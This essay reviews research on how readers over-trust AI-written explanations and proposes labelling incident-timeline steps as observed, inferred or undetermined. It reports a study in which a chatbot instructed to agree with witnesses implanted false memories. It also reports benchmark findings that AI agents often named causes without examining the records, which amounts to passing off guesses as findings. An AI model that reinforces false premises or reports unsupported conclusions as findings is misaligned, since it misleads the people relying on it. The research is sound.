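The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a description to be more probable when a detail is added to it. The best-known example in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) is about a woman called Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because feminism fitted the description of her. The paper's problems about causes are more similar to a timeline.

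In one of these, half of 245 students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The other half estimated the chance that a California earthquake would cause such a flood that year. The geometric means were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together. Forecasters made the same mistake. At a congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, judged possible events of 1983. They estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, and the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break at 0.47%.

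Adding a motive can also make an account seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by how likely they seemed. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict", but 50% did when the first statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman observe that a lawyer who guesses at a motive can make a case more coherent and so more convincing, although the guess can only lower the probability that the case is true.

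The students probably didn't misread "a flood" as a flood without an earthquake, because each saw only one version. The earthquake may instead have reminded students of a danger they had overlooked, in which case the mistake was the low estimate for the flood alone. The result is much the same for someone reading a timeline, because the paragraph brings a leak to mind and doesn't mention the sales report.

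A causal link between two details seems to explain much of why people judge the pair more likely than one of them alone. Of 115 students, 58% thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% of another group made the equivalent error.

The fallacy is fairly easy to reduce, at least in simple problems. In a version that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking them first what share of the men were over 55 cut this to 31%. Asking for counts out of 100 men cut it to 25%, and doing both cut it to 11%. A reviewer of the checkout paragraph could similarly ask how often a new release leaks connections before reading that this one did, though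 nobody seems to have tried this with incident reports.

### Explanations that stop the questions

The explanation a language model gives with an answer is the closest equivalent to a story in model-written text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The study measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer, and readers couldn't see this probability.

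The researchers measured how well the models' confidence and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

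In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Readers were more confident in an answer after a long explanation, but no better at telling whether it was right. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how readers use a model's answers. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

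| Theta's response | Readers agreed when Theta was right | Readers agreed when Theta was wrong | Had a follow-up question when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong. Explanations raised agreement whether or not Theta was right, though only by about five points when it was wrong. For an investigation, the drop in follow-up questions shown in the last column is more worrying. About two-thirds of readers wanted to ask something more about a wrong answer when it had no explanation, but little more than a quarter did when it had one. An explanation in a timeline could likewise stop people from asking about the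 sales report.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and slightly increased agreement with right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some participants said an answer without sources made them suspicious, so the links probably also influenced people who didn't open them. Participants who opened a source reached the right answer despite being shown a wrong one 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, which would explain part of the difference.

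Readers were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to do this. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. With only three contradictory examples, differences between the questions could account for some of this gap. But if the pattern holds more widely, a model that glosses over the unexplained parts of an incident makes its mistakes harder to catch.

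### A chatbot that agrees with the witness

A fluent partner can also affect what people remember seeing. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. A control group skipped these questions. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later remembered as real:

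| How people answered the misleading questions | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| In a written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| To a chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| To a chatbot that used a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language model asked the same questions as the fixed script but also responded to the answers. When a witness agreed that the robbers had a car, the model praised the witness and added that the camera had probably filmed it. This remark followed sensibly from a false premise, as did Henry's story about adopting his children.

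The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with whatever people said, so the experiment shows how much this agreement adds to the effect of misleading questions, not how ordinary AI text affects memory. The chatbot's effect was initially about ten points larger than the scripted chatbot's. Within a week, the gap between the language model group and the control group narrowed from 26 points to 16 because the control group's memories got worse.

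### Doctors, engineers and analysts

Few studies have put a faulty generated account in front of professionals who would have to act on it. The police experiments come closest. In those, officers missed a false statement about a knife, and supervisors could not pick out the AI-assisted reports but rated them lower for accuracy. Studies of engineers are very small. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, had six practitioners assess generated reports on two real test failures, and asked mainly which of two systems wrote better ones. *ARGUS* (2026) also relied on six engineers, all from one on-call team, who assessed their own company's tool. They check each command the tool suggests before running it, which protects against a harmful command more than a wrong diagnosis. An engineer could confirm that the command to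 withdraw version 2.4 is safe even if version 2.4 did not cause the problem.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres. Most said they valued language models for routine work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Limiting models to report writing may protect analysts less than it seems to, because the model still supplies the verbs that link the events. Analysts' practice may also differ from what they say. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months and found that the analysts used models to make sense of evidence and build up context. Neither study measured how often analysts accept a wrong explanation.

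A study of doctors provides better evidence, though it concerns diagnoses rather than timelines. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw a model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the model's advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

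The results look different when split by whether the physician thought at least one source supported the model's answer:

| Situation | Desirable response | No source seemed to support the model | A source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right | Switch to the model's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong | Keep own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

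When a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, physicians who had been right switched to that answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. A physician who found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Trusting a supported answer was also generally reasonable, since on questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting source and 65.8% otherwise.

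Sources made Kim's readers less likely to accept wrong answers, but those sources were mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of seeing that it contradicted the answer. In the physicians' difficult cases, the source seemed to support the mistake. Sources would probably also seem to support a false link between two real events. A reader who looked up the two log entries cited for the leak would find them exactly as described and might give up a justified doubt.

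Readers were harder to sway in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with advice from AI. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice succeeded. The experts changed from wrong to right only 29 times. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The advice was a number, which gives a reader less to be persuaded by than a story does.

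Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were sceptical of a model's conclusions when they couldn't see how it had obtained its evidence. Their scepticism is healthy, but a model can overcome it with evidence that only looks relevant. A randomised study by Jabbour et al., cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

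Professionals probably err in the same direction as lay readers, since the forecasters and the dermatologists made similar mistakes. The effect may be smaller for engineers, who can check the logs, whereas most of Steyvers's participants knew little about the subjects and could not have found the answers themselves. But expertise can also make an account easier to believe, because someone who has seen many bad releases may more readily accept that there was another.

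In these experiments, accepting a true answer also counts as correct reliance, even if nothing supported the answer. Almost no one has tested how well readers notice missing support, as opposed to errors.

### What a hedge costs

Readers pay attention to expressions of doubt. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues began the explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step for all three models. But the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so right answers lost trust along with wrong ones, and readers remained poor at telling them apart.

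The phrases became useful when they matched the model's own confidence. The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording had reflected how confident the model was. In that subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and readers were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so it doesn't show that readers would behave the same way if a model hedged consistently. Readers also answered no more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but did not know what to put in its place. An engineer who reads that the cause is uncertain can at least look for a list of connections.

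Other ways of showing uncertainty include highlighting the doubtful parts of a response. In their summary of the research, Kim and colleagues write that some of these methods help people rely on models appropriately and others don't.

Lower trust has a price in right answers refused. Physicians who saw no supporting source resisted nearly all the wrong advice, but they also turned down about two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them. Whether a more guarded presentation is worth it depends on how often the model is right. Kim's figures allow a rough calculation. Readers who saw both an explanation and sources answered correctly 79.9% of the time when the model was right and 23.1% when it was wrong. With sources alone, the figures were 73.4% and 31.8%. If the model is right in a share q of cases, including the explanation produces more correct answers when

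0.799q + 0.231(1 − q) > 0.734q + 0.318(1 − q),

which is true when q is above about 0.57. The agents in OpenRCA 2.0 named the exact set of root causes only about a fifth of the time, so by this reckoning an engineer would do better with their sources and no explanation. The threshold comes from yes-or-no trivia and shouldn't be taken literally for outages. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas accepting a false cause may end an inquiry and rejecting a true one usually only prolongs it.

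Some of the harm from hedging probably comes from applying it too broadly. Steyvers's phrases applied to the whole answer, which makes sense for a quiz question, but some statements in a timeline are much better supported than others. Putting "I am not sure" at the top of the checkout paragraph would make readers doubt the errors at 10:03, which are in the log, as much as the leak, which is not.

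## Labelling each step as observed or inferred

A writer can label each event, and each link between events, as observed or inferred instead of hedging the whole account. Air accident investigators and intelligence analysts already follow similar rules, which a model can also use when it writes a timeline.

### Rules from air accidents and intelligence

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation governs how countries investigate air accidents. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, lists the four parts of a final report as factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. According to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the factual part tells the history of the flight to show how the accident happened, but leaves out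 why. The analysis interprets those facts and may not add new ones. A database crash at 10:06 that first appeared in the analysis would break this rule, and a reviewer could catch the error by checking whether the factual part mentions the crash.

The manual also requires investigators to express the same degree of certainty from one part of the report to the next. If they call an event likely in the analysis, they must call it likely in the conclusion. When the evidence doesn't establish a cause, they should have "no hesitation" in saying that it remains undetermined, though they may give the most likely scenario with a qualifier. If a flight recorder yielded no data, they explain why in the factual part, whereas the checkout paragraph didn't mention its missing database log.

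The separation isn't complete, because the factual part may include a reconstruction of the flight path, which takes some inference. ICAO therefore asks investigators to mention the evidence behind the reconstruction.

*Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish source information from their own assumptions and judgments. They should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Blaming version 2.4 for the outage assumes that nothing else opened many database connections between 09:58 and 10:02. Writing that assumption down makes it easier to notice that the sales report scheduled for 10:00 could also have opened them.

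ODNI also asks for plausible alternatives and indicators that would change a judgment. It warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That warning would rule out marking every link in a timeline as undetermined.

The two sets of rules differ on rival explanations. ICAO wants the analysis to discuss competing hypotheses but doesn't want the final statement of causes to list possible ones. That works in a long document with a separate analysis. ODNI's approach suits an outage timeline better, because a timeline is often only a paragraph, and if it leaves out the sales report, the reader may never hear of it.

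### What PROV and CASE can store

Software can keep such labels only if its file format has a place for them. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, is a general format for recording provenance, the history of how something came to exist. It describes entities (things such as files), activities that use or produce them, and agents that bear some responsibility. A PROV file for the checkout paragraph could record that a model's run used the log and produced the paragraph, and that a particular engineer was responsible for the run.

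PROV can also state that one entity derives from another, but it doesn't specify when that is true. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint even though the painter used it while making the painting. Similarly, a model can read the log but base its claim about the leak on its general knowledge of outages, and a list of the files it read wouldn't show the difference.

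CASE, a shared format for digital forensics, stores an investigator's actions in more detail. *Adding Clarity to a Foundational Concept in Cyber Investigations* (Casey, 2026) gives an entry for copying a hard drive. The entry identifies the drive, the copying program, the examiner, the start and end times, the resulting file and the chain-of-custody records. These details describe how the evidence was handled, without interpreting it.

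In 2021 the Linux Foundation, which was taking over the CASE project, said that CASE was developing a way to represent inferences made by people and by computers. Bollé's conference talk *Bridging the Gap* presents a proposal for representing them. Each entry would hold the evidence, a hypothesis, the method, a degree of certainty and the reasoning. Investigators would normally record at least two competing hypotheses.

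His main example is a photograph on a suspect's phone that seems to show Ciampino airport. The two competing hypotheses are that the phone was at the airport and that it was somewhere else. Whether the suspect was holding the phone is a separate question that needs its own evidence, such as a selfie.

His other example shows why the entry should include the reasoning. In a fraud investigation, two pairs of email addresses had the same similarity score. The investigators linked the pair that contained uncommon names, but not "rent4b&b" and "rentairbnb", because words related to Airbnb are common. An entry with only the score would have made the two decisions look inconsistent.

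### The checkout log in nine rows

A labelled timeline can give every event and every link between events its own row, with a status and the identifiers of its records. Three statuses are enough for most purposes: observed, inferred and undetermined. A step counts as inferred only if the records support it better than its rivals. If they support no explanation over the others, the step is undetermined. For an inferred or undetermined step, the row also lists any rival explanations and the record that would decide between them.

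Suppose the log's six entries have the identifiers L1 to L6, in order, and the calendar entry for the sales report is C1.

| Step | Status | Records | Rival explanations | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.4 went live, 09:58 | Observed | L1 | | |
| Connections reached their limit, 10:02 | Observed | L2 | | |
| What used up the connections | Undetermined | L1, L2, C1 | A leak in version 2.4, the sales report, or both | List of programs holding connections at 10:02 |
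| Checkout began returning errors, 10:03 | Observed | L3 | | |
| The connection limit caused the errors | Inferred | L2, L3 | A separate fault in checkout | Error messages from 10:03 |
| What the database did from 10:03 to 10:11 | Undetermined | L4 | | Logs from the machine that runs the database |
| An engineer restarted the database, 10:11 | Observed | L5 | | |
| The errors stopped, 10:12 | Observed | L6 | | |
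| The restart ended the errors | Inferred | L5, L6 | Whatever held the connections finished on its own | Connection count from just before 10:11 |

The same content also fits in a paragraph:

> Version 2.4 went live at 09:58, and database connections reached their limit at 10:02. The records do not show what used them up. It could have been a leak in version 2.4, the sales report scheduled for 10:00, or both. A list of the programs holding connections at 10:02 would probably show which. The limit very probably caused the checkout errors that began at 10:03. The database log is missing from 10:03 to 10:11, when an engineer restarted the database. The errors stopped a minute later, probably because of the restart.

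This is about twice as long as the original, and it tells the engineers what to look for next.

"Observed" has a narrow meaning here. If an engineer writes in a chat that the database was struggling at 09:50, the message is observed, but the database problem is only reported. Likewise, when an AI agent explains why it restarted, its statement is observed, but the cause it gives is only reported.

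Two careful engineers could draw the line between inferred and undetermined in different places. One might call the restart's effect undetermined because so much of the database log is missing. The column of rival explanations at least lets a reader see what they disagree about.

Each status also needs a rule for when it can change. *PAGR* (2026), a mathematical framework for systems that answer questions from stored documents, divides statements into base facts, derived facts and hypotheses. A source directly supports a base fact, and a derived fact follows from base facts by fixed rules, as "four minutes passed" follows from two timestamps. Neither a score nor a model's assertion can turn a hypothesis into a base fact or a derived fact. Under that rule, the third row would stay undetermined even if ten more models named version 2.4 as the cause, but a list of open connections could change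 it.

### Who assigns the label

The easiest method is to have the model label its own text, but clear instructions don't make this reliable. Das and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied evidence, give references and state limitations, yet the phone reports still contained many unsupported claims. The researchers also had a label for claims that went beyond the evidence or left out a necessary qualifier. A timeline needs that label too, because "the limit caused the errors" is too strong when the evidence supports only "very probably caused".

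*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) gave four models a firm's entire public record and a list of questions. The models had to cite records with exact quotations, or answer "UNDETERMINED" if the evidence was insufficient. Most of their quotations were accurate, but their answers often did not follow from them. According to the paper, this happens because a model produces the answer and its citation together, so nothing forces the answer to follow from the quotation.

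The same study's own program gave 512 correct answers, but 465 of them were labelled as guesses of the most common answer. Guessing that answer every time would have produced 479 correct answers. Without the labels, the program's result would have looked much better than it was.

A second model can check the first one's labels. *GenProve* (2026), which trains models to attach detailed provenance to what they write, compared a model judge's scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.94. That correlation compares whole systems, so the judge could still be wrong about many individual sentences, which matter most to someone reading one timeline. A checking model may also accept the same familiar cause as the first model, because models tend to share errors.

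The third method uses an ordinary program to do the matching. *INDRA* (2026) describes a tool for exploring archives of documents from the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries. A fixed script marks any claim it can't find in the supplied documents as "domain knowledge", meaning that it came from the model's training, so the label doesn't depend on the model's account of where it got the claim.

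Programs are good at checking the observed rows because they can compare times, names and identifiers. They can also confirm links that a record states outright, such as which process started another or, in the banking study, which record a label stood for. They can't determine whether running out of connections caused the errors. One sensible way to divide the work is for a program to label steps as "observed", for the model to propose inferred links, and for a person or a second model to argue against those links.

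Readers should be able to see who assigned each label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, suggests recording whether the running software logged a connection, a model or person inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it about itself. In one of the survey's comparisons, no system reported protecting its logs against later changes, so relying on even a logged connection means trusting whoever keeps the log.

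### Cards that the model cannot edit

*EviRCA* uses ordinary code to collect the evidence before passing it to a language model. For each measurement, the code works out what is normal over a full day, then looks for a lasting departure from that during the half hour in question. It uses different tests for measurements that usually sit near zero, where an ordinary test would raise false alarms, and for those that usually sit near their maximum, where an ordinary test would miss faults. It also searches request traces for slow or failed calls, and searches logs for unusual bursts of messages.

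The results go onto "evidence cards". Each card lists a component, a type of resource (such as processor time), when the trouble began, the supporting measurements and some possible causes. The model examines the cards and related data through a fixed set of read-only tools. It can't run code or search the raw telemetry, and it takes the time in its answer from a card.

In one case, the cards included two databases with brief jumps in connections just after 04:00, two slow programs and two busy machines. The model ruled out the databases because users' requests didn't suffer until 04:19. It then compared the slowest program with a healthy one on the same machine, which pointed to a fault in the program rather than the machine. Each step refers to a record that a reader could look up.

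On the original OpenRCA, the system got 43.9% of cases fully right with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 40.6% with Qwen 3.7 Plus. Two earlier methods using the same models reached at most 15.2%. With DeepSeek, the system processed 15 to 26 times less text than an agent that explored the telemetry freely.

The model still had difficulty linking evidence when the evidence was better. In most failed cases with a single fault, the cards included the faulty component but the model drew the wrong inference. The cards lacked that component in only 22.5% of these failures. The model chose a component further along that looked worse in 35%, chose the wrong reason in 21%, and got the propagation path wrong in 14%.

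The cards, too, include some inferences. If several programs on one machine slow down together, the code creates a card for the machine, even if the machine's own measurements look normal. This step is useful, since accuracy on one of the three systems fell by 37.3 percentage points without it. But a timeline should still label the machine's fault as inferred and cite the slow programs, even though a fixed procedure makes the inference repeatable.

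The code can also miss the true component, which was absent from the cards in 89.6% of one system's failed cases that involved network faults. The model can't recover what the cards leave out. When nothing crosses its threshold, the code supplies the nearest weak leads so that the model always has something to consider. It keeps these separate from the stronger cards, which in effect labels them as weak. But in a real investigation, when there are only weak leads, the right answer may be "undetermined".

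### Grading the records an agent opened

*DataTrace* has agents find faults in databases where each table feeds the next, and grades the answer separately from the records behind it. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million, with no error message. An exchange-rate table is supplying the previous day's rates. The payments table uses them to convert amounts to dollars, and the wrong amounts pass through a revenue table to the dashboard.

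Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the source of the fault. One inspected the rates and the payments and traced how they connect, while the other guessed after reading only the dashboard and a build log. The benchmark counts a correct answer as supported if the agent opened at least half of the objects on the route from the planted fault.

Seven commercial models each worked through 64 tasks twice. On average they named the right cause 48% of the time, and about 18% of their correct answers lacked support. Four of the seven show how little that share has to do with accuracy:

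| Model | Right cause | Right cause with support | Share of right answers without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

All 75 unsupported answers came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message. When a number was wrong but no error appeared, as on the revenue dashboard, all 105 correct answers had support. Agents apparently skipped the investigation when the error text revealed the answer. In a pilot, GPT-5 found every renamed column, but the benchmark flagged 92% of those answers as lucky guesses.

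"Lucky guess" seems harsh for some of these. An error message that names the missing column is a record, and an engineer would reasonably start from it. But the message doesn't show where upstream the name changed, so the agent reported as a finding something it only had grounds to suspect. The benchmark also accepts only one route per task, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. An agent can also open every object on the route and ignore what it reads, so the score shows that the agent had the evidence a supported answer needs, but not that it used it.

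Rewarding agents for opening the right records seems to help. The researchers had a Qwen model attempt each training task several times and rewarded correct answers more when it had inspected more of the route. On about 500 tasks not used in training, the share of correct answers that had support rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. When they instead trained the model to imitate ideal investigations, its accuracy fell to 17.1%, it covered only 7% of the accepted routes, and more than half of its correct answers had no support. It may have learned what a correct answer looks like without learning to investigate.

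### A real citation for the wrong claim

A citation can be genuine and still not support the claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a proposed format for AI output, therefore records separately whether a source is present and whether it supports the claim. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tests whether cited text supports an answer. It numbers the sentences in a text, has a model answer a question and list the sentences that support its answer, then asks the same question with only those sentences supplied. About half of the models' citations did not reproduce the original answer.

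This test catches careless citations but would probably miss the supposed leak. A model that saw only L1 and L2 and had to say what used up the connections might well blame version 2.4 again. The citation would pass because the model makes the same unsupported inference each time. Having a checker argue from L1, L2 and C1 that the sales report used up the connections would reveal more. If that argument is about as good as the one for the leak, the link is undetermined.

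An inference can also be wrongly recorded as "observed". The evidence card for a machine with normal measurements is one example, and the agent that summarised its session as "version 2.4 leaked connections" and later read the summary as fact is another. A program that assigns the "observed" label should therefore accept only original records, and treat summaries and computed results as pointers to those records.

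### Links without a row of their own

Labels on whole sentences miss causal claims made by the words that connect them. In "Version 2.4 went live at 09:58. As a result, the database ran out of connections at 10:02", both events were observed and have sound citations, and only "as a result" is doubtful. "Therefore", "so" and "which" can also add a causal claim, as can verbs such as "exhausted".

Splitting a text into small factual claims before checking them can make this worse. If a checker splits those two sentences into "version 2.4 went live" and "the database ran out of connections", it will approve both without examining the link between them. Das and colleagues split compound statements only when the pieces kept the original meaning and context. This is a good rule, but applying it takes care. A simpler safeguard is to have a program flag causal words and require each one to match a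 link in the table.

Labelling each step still won't flag a causal link that the text only implies. "Version 2.4 went live. Four minutes later, the database ran out of connections" contains no causal word, but many readers will infer that the release caused the failure, particularly if the text doesn't mention the sales report. Stating between the two events when the sales report was scheduled to run would help more than labelling either event.

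### Labels that don't survive the next summary

People shorten timelines as they pass them on. An engineer's table becomes a paragraph for a manager, then one line in a monthly review. "The records do not show whether version 2.4 or the sales report used up the connections" can easily become "outage following the version 2.4 release". That line gives the order of events accurately, but most people will take it to mean that the release caused the outage.

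Words of doubt are easy to drop because they often look like style. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared text by language models, human experts and human non-experts, and counted phrases that express hesitancy without real grounds for it. Their density was 0.114 in the models' text and about 0.057 in the text of both human groups. If half the sentences in a draft contain "may" or "potentially" out of habit, whoever shortens it can't tell which of these words express real doubt.

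A label is harder to lose when it is stored in a separate field. Jiao and colleagues tested handoffs in which one model investigates and another writes the final answer without seeing the sources. In one version, the first model passes on only a short briefing. In another, it adds a structured record of whether the key claim rests on independent sources, a single unverified source or sources that cite one another in a circle, and of whether anyone has verified it. The second model is instructed to take this record into account.

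The checkout table could stay attached to its summaries in the same way. Anyone who shortened the paragraph would have to keep each link's identifier, so that a program could look up the link's status. If someone wrote in the monthly review that version 2.4 caused the outage, the program would find "undetermined" in the third row and send the sentence back.

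## Putting probabilities on inferred links

In the labelled checkout timeline, two links are marked "inferred", although one is stronger than the other. A probability can express that difference, but readers need a reason to believe it.

### Counting how often 80% comes true

Nobody can check a single probability. If version 2.4 did leak, a model that gave the leak 60% and one that gave it 90% could both have been reasonable. Calibration is a property of many statements together. Suppose a model stated 100 links in past outages, and later evidence settled all of them:

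| Stated confidence | Links | Turned out true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The model is well calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 90%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of links that are true, weighted by the number of links in each row. Only the last row has a gap, so the error is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

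A model can have a low calibration error without distinguishing true links from false ones. Since 66 of the 100 links were true, a model that assigned 66% to every link would have an error of zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns about such constant forecasts. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore also reports how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the same measure that Steyvers and colleagues used for readers.

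The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (q − o)² over all links, where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the link was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A link stated at 90% scores 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false. The model in the table scores 0.234, slightly worse than the 0.224 it would get by assigning 66% to every link. Assigning 60% in the last row would have lowered its score to 0.216.

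The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a link has a true probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q = p. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and researchers use them to train models as well as to grade them.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated overall and still fail in predictable ways. Suppose a model gives 80% to every cause it names, and is right 95% of the time when it names a deployment and 65% when it names a scheduled job. If it names each equally often, its calibration error is zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could predict which answers were more likely to be wrong.

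### Three links and a probability of 0.432

The records alone leave the cause of the shop's exhausted connections undetermined. An engineer who knows how often the shop's releases misbehave might still put a leak in version 2.4 at 0.6. Suppose the engineer also gives the other links probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier links hold:

| Link | Probability, if the earlier links hold |
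|---|---|
| Version 2.4 used up the connections | 0.6 |
| Running out of connections caused the errors | 0.9 |
| The restart ended the errors | 0.8 |

The probability that the whole story is true is the product, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. Each link is more likely true than false, but the story is more likely than not to contain a false link. This risk grows with the number of links. The longest attack chain in DiagChain has 68 steps. Even if each step had a 99% chance of being right given the ones before, an account of the chain would be entirely right only about half the time (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.505).

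The condition about earlier links matters because the restart is a likelier explanation for the recovery if version 2.4 was leaking. A leak would not have stopped on its own at 10:11, but a sales report might have finished then. Suppose the last link has a probability of 0.8 with a leak and 0.5 without one. Its unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. Multiplying by 0.68 instead of 0.8 would give 0.367, which is too low.

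A single confidence for the whole account doesn't show which link is weakest. Three links at about 0.756 each would also give 0.432. In the checkout case, the engineer can test the first link, rated 0.6, against the list of programs holding connections at 10:02. If the list confirms the leak, the probability of the whole account rises to 0.72. If it shows the sales report instead, the engineer can withdraw the first link and keep the second. If all three links were equally doubtful, no single record would help as much.

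Different decisions also depend on different links. Withdrawing version 2.4 makes sense mainly if the first link is true, while an alarm for low connections is worth having if the second is. A manager who reads "43% confident" can't tell which decision the number applies to, and one who reads "80% confident" may apply it to the leak when it was the model's estimate for the connection limit.

### Asking the same question ten times

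One way to get a probability is to ask the model repeatedly and see how often it changes its answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes the best-known version, from 2024. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, by testing whether each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

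If six answers give version 2.4 as the cause and four give the sales report, the entropy is about 0.67. If all ten give version 2.4, the entropy is zero, even if their wording differs.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.790, where guessing would score 0.5. Three alternative methods scored between 0.687 and 0.698. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old.

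For longer texts, the researchers split each biography GPT-4 had written into separate claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers measured how much the answers disagreed. The same approach would suit a timeline because it scores each claim separately, but the questions have to cover links between events ("What used up the connections?") as well as the events themselves. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different and flagged a correct answer. It could make the same mistake with "a database problem" and "a connection leak".

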